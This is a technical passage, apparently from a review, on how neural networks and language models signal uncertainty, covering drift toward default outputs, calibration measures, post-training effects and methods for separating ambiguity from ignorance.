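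Each network was trained with one of three loss functions. Some predicted class probabilities, some predicted the reward for each possible action, and some predicted a number, such as a person's age, with a margin of uncertainty. In all three groups, outputs generally moved closer to the best constant guess as the unfamiliarity score rose. In the networks that predicted a margin of uncertainty, that margin grew, which helps rule out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make every output smaller.

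The evidence from text is weaker. The only text dataset consisted of Amazon reviews, and to make the new reviews differ more from the training data, the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could lower confidence.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers:

1. Training leaves each layer's weights responding strongly to a few patterns of activation, and familiar inputs mostly produce those patterns.
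2. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that overlap less with the weights, so multiplication by the weights gives smaller results.
3. The loss repeats from layer to layer, and the signal from the input shrinks.
4. The biases don't depend on the input, so they end up setting most of the output.
5. The output that the biases produce on their own is close to the best constant guess.

For example, suppose a signal starts at 10, and each of two layers passes on 90% of it for a familiar input but only 10% for an unfamiliar one. The familiar signal ends at 8.1 and the unfamiliar one at 0.1. Suppose also that the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by this final signal plus 0.4 from the biases. The probability of "cat" is then 99.98% for the familiar input and 62% for the unfamiliar one, close to the 60% that the biases alone would give.

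The researchers tested each part of this explanation in networks trained on digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank and overlapped less with the weights. They calculated what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the best constant guess. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, showed the same trends, as did smaller networks with layer normalisation.

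The drift can lead a network to abstain. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 points and abstaining earned 0. One network learned to predict the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for the reward of naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0, so the system will abstain when the network's predictions drift to these constants.

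A network trained to predict the reward for each possible answer, including "abstain", abstained more often as images became less familiar, although its training included no unfamiliar images. A standard classifier, for which the right answer in training was always a class, almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more on unfamiliar ones, and its advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The same drift in a network's outputs can therefore produce caution or a forced guess, depending on what the engineers chose to have the network predict.

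The outputs did not always drift toward the best constant guess. When the researchers altered digits specifically to mislead a classifier, the signal grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from that guess. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted when they blurred the photographs, but not when they added speckled noise. With the noise, it predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

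### Missing features and new features

The speckled faces suggest that confidence depends on whether the input contains patterns the network has learned to detect. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) developed this idea for image classifiers in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. The last hidden layer of such a network contains features, which are units that respond to learned patterns such as fur or a wing. If a network trained on dogs and boats receives a picture of a bottle, few of its dog and boat features respond, and the logits are low. According to the hypothesis, the low logits reflect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of bottle features.

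Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures from those classes activated about ten features above a set level, while pictures from the other four activated about six. To find out which features mattered, they trained another network on eight kinds of object, then blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. Features that changed must have depended on the object. They then showed the network 857 photographs of seven new kinds of object.

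Almost all the variation in the top logit came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its logit. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, that logit was 7.5 points lower than in a typical familiar image, and these features accounted for 6.2 of those points.

Results also matched three testable predictions of the hypothesis. If the signal consists of missing features, hiding a familiar object should make it look new, and blurring familiar objects reduced the AUROC for separating them from new ones from 0.67 to 0.54. More specialised features should improve detection, and training on 80 additional classes raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.76 to 0.89. A score based on the features relevant to one class should also work better than a distance that weights features the same way for every class. On CIFAR-10, the highest logit reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared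 with 0.60 for the distance.

Treating missing features as a sign of novelty leads to both false alarms and missed detections. A familiar dog behind a fence may look new because the fence hides most of its features, and an unknown animal next to a familiar dog may go unnoticed because the dog activates all the familiar features. New categories that closely resemble familiar ones also tend to receive confident answers, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

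Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily raise a logit to hide a new object, and might be able to lower enough logits to cause a false alarm. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later studied both kinds of attack. The altered digits that made the signal grow also fit the prediction.

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning features from data that lacks the new classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. If a network has no features for a new object, no method that reads its last hidden layer could detect it.

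*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) looks for new features in the input instead. One of its examples is a detector that should accept only rockets but also accepts planes, because their features resemble those of rockets. The paper uses B-cos networks, in which the calculation for each input reduces to a single linear map, much like the maps Golden extracted from language models. Training encourages this map to line up with the parts of the input that the network can interpret.

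The angle between the map and the input therefore indicates how much of the input the network has failed to account for, a comparison missing from its ordinary output. Adding this measure to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests.

### Information lost in the final layer

Some information about new features does reach the last hidden layer, but Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that the final layer discards much of it, because a small weight almost erases the feature it multiplies. Suppose the "cat" weights are 1 and 0.01. A cat with features of 3 and 0 gets a logit of 3, and an unknown animal with features of 3 and 8 gets 3.08. The second feature barely changes the cat logit, even though it clearly separates the two animals. Such small weights are useful in ordinary classification because they stop features meant for other classes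 from interfering.

In one ImageNet class, the top logit averaged 9.0 for real members and 8.1 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to the class, so the two groups are hard to tell apart by logit alone. The COSTARR method compares an image's features, both before and after weighting, with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the resulting similarity by the rescaled logit. The combined score was 0.65 for the real members and 0.37 for the unknown images.

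Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five network designs, using ImageNet as the familiar data. They set the rejection threshold beforehand on other images and measured how often the system either labelled a familiar image correctly or rejected an unknown one. On a set of unknown images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, one of the newer networks scored 0.79 with COSTARR and 0.72 with the highest logit alone.

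Whether small weights are the main cause of the loss is less clear. In an older network, comparing only the features scored 0.68 on a related measure before weighting and 0.37 after, so the weights did matter there. In the newer network, both versions scored 0.81 to two decimal places, while the highest logit scored 0.71. This suggests that the newer network loses most of the information when it adds the weighted features into a single number.

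In either case, much as with the imaginary blur unit in the cat-and-dog network, the activations contain information about unfamiliarity that the answer barely reflects. COSTARR uses this information, but it does so outside the network and relies on stored averages from the training data.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute how general the shrinking signal is. They see no consistent pattern in earlier studies, some of which found smaller features for unknown images while others found larger ones. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Kang and colleagues measured the signal after multiplication by a layer's weights, so large features could still give a small result if they overlapped little with those weights. But the features in the last hidden layer are also the product of earlier multiplications, so if they are larger for unknown images, the signal has not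 shrunk on its way there. The drift is common but doesn't hold for every network.

### Size and content

The two-layer calculation also shows how the two main results fit together. The unfamiliar input's signal shrank from 10 to 0.1, which left the decision to the biases. If the same input is 1,000 times larger, the signal ends at 100, the biases are negligible, and the network is almost certain. Hein and colleagues keep an input's content fixed and let its size grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change the content and keep the size within an ordinary range, and their theoretical analysis explicitly limits input size. Rocha and colleagues likewise conclude that each result is correct in its own domain.

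Most unfamiliar images that a deployed classifier receives differ from the training images in content, so the drift is usually the better guide to its confidence. Premise 5 does not hold as a general rule for these images, but it is nearly true for some, such as inputs built to mislead the network and new objects made of familiar features. Extremely large input values are a realistic danger mainly where nothing limits their size, for example when a faulty sensor reports a value thousands of times too large.

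The default can also mislead. Rocha and colleagues consider it in some respects more dangerous than runaway confidence, because a typical-looking answer attracts less suspicion. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set were healthy, a network that drifted to the best constant guess would label an unreadable scan healthy with 95% confidence. The drift leads to low confidence only if the training classes were reasonably balanced.

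### Whether the drift counts as a mechanism

Under the definition given earlier, a component's activity must track error or unfamiliarity, and altering it must change behaviour in the expected direction. The combined strength of the familiar features partly meets this definition. It tends to fall for unfamiliar images. Calculating the output with this strength set to zero gives the cautious default, and attacks that increase it make the network more confident. In the reward experiment, the drift also changed what the system did. The definition allows a component to be a pattern across many units that nobody designed, so the lack of a dedicated detector doesn't rule it out.

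The pattern, however, reflects a shortage of evidence that the network has learned to recognise, and this shortage can have different causes. An image classifier responds in much the same way to an unknown animal and to a familiar dog behind a fence. This response is a good reason to distrust the classifier's prediction, but it does not show whether the object is unfamiliar or only partly hidden.

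The drift is therefore a mechanism that lowers confidence when familiar features are missing, which refutes premise 4 in its strongest form. It is not a general mechanism for recognising outliers, because it fails on any outlier that activates enough familiar features. It also offers little protection against errors on familiar inputs. A hastily written 4 that looks like a 9 has most of the features of a 9, so the signal stays strong and the network can confidently classify it as a 9.

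## Whether a network's probabilities match its error rate

A single confident mistake, such as reading a hasty 4 as a 9, doesn't show that a network's confidence is unreliable. Of all the answers to which a network gives a probability of 95%, one in 20 should be wrong. A network is calibrated when its probabilities match its error rate in this way at every level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

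P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where confidence means the probability of the network's top answer.

To measure how far a network is from this ideal, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

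ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, acc_m is the share right and conf_m is the average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 45/50 = 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.75 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
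| 50–70% | 20 | 0.55 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.09, but this value depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence is 0.81 and the share of correct answers is 0.76, so the ECE falls to 0.05. It falls because the underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the upper two.

### Why training favours calibration

Classifiers and language models usually train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 70% on a large group of similar pictures, but only 60% of them show cats and the rest show dogs. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, and every other value gives a higher loss. Training therefore pushes the probability towards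 the true frequency, even though the network is never given that frequency.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that even an imperfect network is close to calibrated if no simple readjustment of its probabilities would reduce the loss by much. They consider it plausible that well-trained networks meet this condition, because training tends to find easy improvements.

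Fitting the training set too closely undoes the effect. A large network can learn to label almost every training example correctly. The right confidence on those examples is close to 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the probabilities rise from 90% to 99.9%. But the network still makes mistakes on new examples, so it becomes overconfident on them. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image classifier, whose log loss on test images got worse late in training even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

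### Calibration without error recognition

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated. But its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC for spotting errors is 0.5, and a person could not use its probabilities to choose which answers to recheck. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, make the same point about a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of each class, which is the best constant guess from the previous section. A network can therefore be calibrated while ignoring its input.

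The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. The Brier score combines it with calibration. For each answer, take the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the share of predictions that are correct at each confidence level. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the share correct at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

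Three imaginary models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all of them, but the other parts can differ.

| Confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1 |

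The model that gives 98% to its wrong answers has the worst Brier score, but it is the only one whose confidence separates every wrong answer from the right ones. An engineer with some marked answers could correct its probabilities by treating 98% as "wrong". No such correction could identify the errors of the model that always gives 70%, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination is therefore more important than calibration for testing the claim that networks cannot recognise their errors.

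### Image classifiers and changed conditions

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for the five-layer network. Networks with more layers or more units per layer tended to be worse calibrated.

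The researchers removed most of the calibration error with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples kept out of training. In the cat-and-dog network, a temperature of 2 would turn the logits 3 and 1 into 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "cat" would fall from 88% to 73%. In the 110-layer network, the method reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

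Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant, which doesn't change which logit is highest, so the network's answers stay the same. With only two classes, the ranking of answers by confidence also stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling corrects the size of the probabilities without adding information about which answers are wrong.

In later networks, overconfidence did not always grow with accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest designs, including image transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. For one older design, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling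 at about 0.0185.

These results are for familiar images. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, fitted to clean images, kept the ECE low under mild distortion but not under strong distortion. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better.

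This is consistent with the drift towards lower confidence that Kang and colleagues found. Suppose blur reduces a network's accuracy from 90% to 50% but its confidence only from 90% to 75%. Its confidence has correctly fallen, but a network that was perfectly calibrated is now overconfident by 25 points. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened more slowly in the newer designs. They also found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones under changed conditions, though slightly worse calibrated on familiar images.

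An ordinary classifier can't be calibrated on kinds of object it wasn't trained to label, because every label it can give is wrong and its top probability can't fall to zero. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on images that contained no digits, and most of the methods gave confident answers.

### Recent language models

Language models can state a probability in words, and that probability can be much higher than their success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. They removed unclear and already solved problems, which left 87. The model's average probability for these was 62%, and it solved nine (10%).

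The model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem. Its confidence still partly separated the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved two of the 42 problems in its lowest confidence band and three of the eight to which it gave between 80% and 89%. Forecasting its overall solve rate of 10.3% for every problem would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which problem to attempt.

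Part of the measured overconfidence comes from selecting problems for their high estimates. Such a list will contain many overestimates, even if the model's estimates across all problems are less biased. The AUROC is also imprecise because it is based on nine successes, some with closely related proofs.

On questions with known answers, the best models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives an average Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models scored worse than the guessing baseline.

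Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Some of that separation was easy, because a quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence on those questions.

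Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were overconfident mainly on hard questions. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, and the true probability was 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true probability was 92%. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did, as in the blurred photographs.

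Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Developers rarely publish such figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

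### Asking a model about its own answers

Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The largest model studied, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it could see lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and the model chose that option too rarely.

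For open questions, the researchers let the model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer again and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests they mainly taught the model how to use the scale. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short.

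Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the model, and trained it to predict the share of answers that were correct. On new trivia questions, this score separated those the model could usually answer correctly from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86.

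The trivia-trained score was then tested on other kinds of task. On arithmetic, it still ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.194 that fell to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic. On a story-completion test, the trivia-trained score was low for almost everything, and its AUROC was only 0.61.

P(IK) doesn't prove that the original model already contained the information, because the training changed the whole model. The score might also reflect only how hard a question is for any model. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing two similarly capable models that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

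### What post-training changes

A base model is a language model trained with log loss to predict the next token. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the ECE by 0.13. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. The ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.11 in the larger Qwen3 model and from 0.06 to 0.38 in the smaller Gemma 3 model.

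Rewards explain at least part of this. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, and a right answer earns 1 point. If it gives the likelier answer with probability q, it earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points on average, which is highest when q is 1. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest on average when q is 0.6. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 and made its calibration worse.

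Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this explanation on three versions of one model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers with log loss were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences. The researchers measured confidence by sampling 50 answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the largest group's share. By this measure, nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly.

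Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on school mathematics. A model's most common answer was almost always right, but many of its samples reached other answers. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, log loss produces calibration only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, and a model that still has to work out the solution usually can't.

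Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), five of eight models became worse calibrated and three became better, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human preferences, on three different tests. This fix may not generalise, since *BaseCal* (2026) reports that temperature scaling fitted to one set of questions can work much less well on another.

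Developers can also reward calibration directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues with the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. A wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states 60%.

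### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A model's confidence can come from its token probabilities or from a number it writes, and the two often disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, in post-trained models, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, was better calibrated than a stated percentage in all six cases. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.11 for P(True) and 0.41 for stated percentages. But Michael and colleagues found a slight advantage for stated confidence in three models, including the same Llama model.

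Differences between the tests could explain this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, so three out of four were wrong, and a habit of stating high percentages made calibration much worse. Michael and colleagues looked at the answer the model had chosen after reasoning in writing. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right. Token probabilities then measure how well the answer fits the preceding text more than how likely it is to be true.

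Stated confidence can also be coarse. In the age-at-death task, 91% of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer as part of its own reply instead of the user's message, P(True) rose by 16 points on average. The evidence for the answer was identical, so at least that part of the confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

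### Error rates and individual errors

Calibration also shows why premise 2, the missing comparison with the truth, matters less than it seems. Training makes that comparison many times, and the weights summarise how often similar inputs had each label. If a tenth of the shapes that look like a certain kind of 9 were really 4s, log loss would push the network to give "9" a probability of about 90% for those shapes. The network therefore contains graded information about likely error without having a component dedicated to checking.

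A calibrated network's probabilities give the error rate for a group of inputs that the network treats alike. Suppose it labels ten handwritten digits as 9, each with 90% probability, and one is actually a hastily written 4. Because the probabilities are identical, they can't show which label is wrong. Finding the mistake would require a feature that distinguishes the 4 from the real 9s, and a network with that feature could have used it to label the 4 correctly.

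Training does not ensure that a network's probabilities match its error rate on unfamiliar inputs, even across a group of them, because the training loss never included such inputs. The probabilities may still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as the score trained on trivia was on arithmetic, but answers given 90% may not be right nine times out of ten.

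## How uncertainty estimation separates ambiguity from ignorance

Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives each label a probability of 50% for two pictures. One is too blurred for people to label, and the other shows an airplane. Because the outputs are identical, the two pictures can't be distinguished from the outputs alone. With two classes, the softmax probabilities contain only one free number, which reflects both how evenly the evidence is balanced and how little the network has learned about such inputs. More classes add more numbers, but none of them measures only the network's ignorance.

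Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label for a given input. More examples of the same kind don't reduce it, although a new measurement, such as the animal's weight, might. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those true probabilities, and it should shrink as the training data grows. How an engineer should handle a doubtful answer therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty. A sharper camera would help with the blurred picture, and more varied training data would help with the airplane.

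### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate ambiguity from ignorance is to compare several models that all fit the training data. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, but they can differ elsewhere.

The comparison uses entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. For probabilities p_k, the entropy in bits is H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, so a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. For M models with predictions p_1 to p_M and an average prediction p̄,

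H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder, I, estimates the epistemic part. I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is how much, on average, learning which model made the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero when all the models agree.

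| Model 1 (cat/dog) | Model 2 (cat/dog) | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The value 0.47 is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1. In the top two rows, the average prediction is 50/50, and the rows differ only in how much the models disagree. The formula also gives zero epistemic uncertainty when the models make identical predictions, even if they are wrong. For example, if both models had learned the same misleading feature, they could both give the airplane a 90% probability of being a cat.

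### Four ways to obtain disagreement

**Deep ensembles** are the most direct method. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and running every new input through all of them. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that many regard ensembles as the best method in practice, but they need a lot of computation. The measure of uncertainty is also the disagreement between networks, so it doesn't show that any single network contains that information.

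**Dropout at test time** produces varied predictions from one network. Engineers keep disabling random units after training, run the same input through the network many times and compare the results. In the cat-and-dog network, the probability of "cat" is 88% with both hidden units, 27% without the first and 95% without the second. These variants all share one set of trained weights. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that ensembles differ from dropout because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions.

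**The Laplace approximation over the last layer** begins after ordinary training:

1. Engineers freeze every layer except the last.
2. They measure how steeply the training loss rises as the last layer's weights move away from their trained values. A steep rise means the data determine a weight closely, and a slow rise means many other values would fit almost as well.
3. They replace each weight with a bell-shaped distribution of possible values, narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat.
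4. For a new input, they compute the last hidden layer once, then draw many sets of final weights and compare the predictions.

Suppose a logit is the weighted sum of two features, and the weights vary independently with variances of 0.01 and 1. For an input with features of 3 and 0, the logit has a variance of 3² × 0.01 = 0.09. For an input with features of 0 and 3, the variance is 3² × 1 = 9, so the sampled predictions disagree far more. But if an airplane produces the same features as a cat, the predictions for the two will vary by the same amount.

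**Single-pass methods that preserve distances** are designed to prevent this. The best known is SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP changes two parts of the network.

Spectral normalisation limits how much the hidden layers can stretch the distance between two inputs. These layers are residual blocks, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it. If the added part multiplies distances by at most c, and c is below 1, two inputs at a distance d will be between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart after the block. With c = 0.5 and d = 4, that is between 2 and 6, so the block can't merge them. The limit can be looser in practice. The software library *probly* (2026) sets it at 6, which doesn't guarantee a minimum distance.

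The final layer becomes an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. As *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes it, each logit has the variance

φ(x)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of fixed random cosine functions of the input's hidden features, Ψ contains the same functions for the training inputs, and I is now the identity matrix. With only one function, equal to 1 for the new input and for 99 training inputs, the variance would be 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If the function were still 1 for the new input but 0 for every training input, the variance would be 1. The network makes its probabilities less extreme as the variance rises.

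| Method | Training | Work for each input | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | Five full runs | Five passes, with five sets of weights in memory | Comparison between networks |
| Dropout | One run with dropout | Many passes | Comparison between passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | One ordinary run, then an extra calculation | One pass, plus repeats of the final layer | Ordinary activations, combined with stored variances |
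| SNGP | One run with altered layers | One pass, plus a variance calculation | One pass of a modified network |

Liu and colleagues found SNGP competitive with a deep ensemble at classifying images and recognising what users of a conversational system wanted. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), agrees but notes that SNGP can't capture disagreement between substantially different solutions. Like the radial basis function networks, SNGP is an exception to premise 2, because its last layer compares each input with a stored summary of the training data.

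### Whether the two kinds separate in practice

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy formula to 12 methods trained on ImageNet. Images that ranked high on one of the formula's two estimates usually ranked high on the other, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, which suggests that the estimates largely measure the same thing. Some overlap is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

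They also tested how well a larger set of methods identified wrong answers on familiar images. Most had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Two did considerably better, but they were also less accurate, which cancelled the advantage when the researchers used the scores to decide when to abstain. The more elaborate methods therefore added little to an ordinary network's probabilities for detecting errors on familiar inputs.

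Some researchers conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is the wrong starting point. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) recommends starting with a task, such as abstention, and using whichever score works best for it, without calling the score aleatoric or epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes asking how much of the uncertainty new data would be expected to remove. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) cites work in which the epistemic estimate collapsed as models grew, the opposite of what theory predicts.

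*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), which Mucsányi also co-wrote, is a partial reply. It paired the inputs from 13 real datasets with artificial outputs generated by known random processes, so that the true uncertainty of each kind could be calculated. When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, which is what most methods try to estimate, the true epistemic and aleatoric values had a correlation of 0.42. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.36 in a deep ensemble and 0.46 in a version of SNGP, so neither method's estimates were much more correlated than the true values.

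However, separate estimates can still be inaccurate. Across 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. That comparison defined epistemic uncertainty more broadly, to include the model's systematic error, which most methods largely missed. The tests also involved predicting numbers rather than classes, so they don't disprove the ImageNet result.

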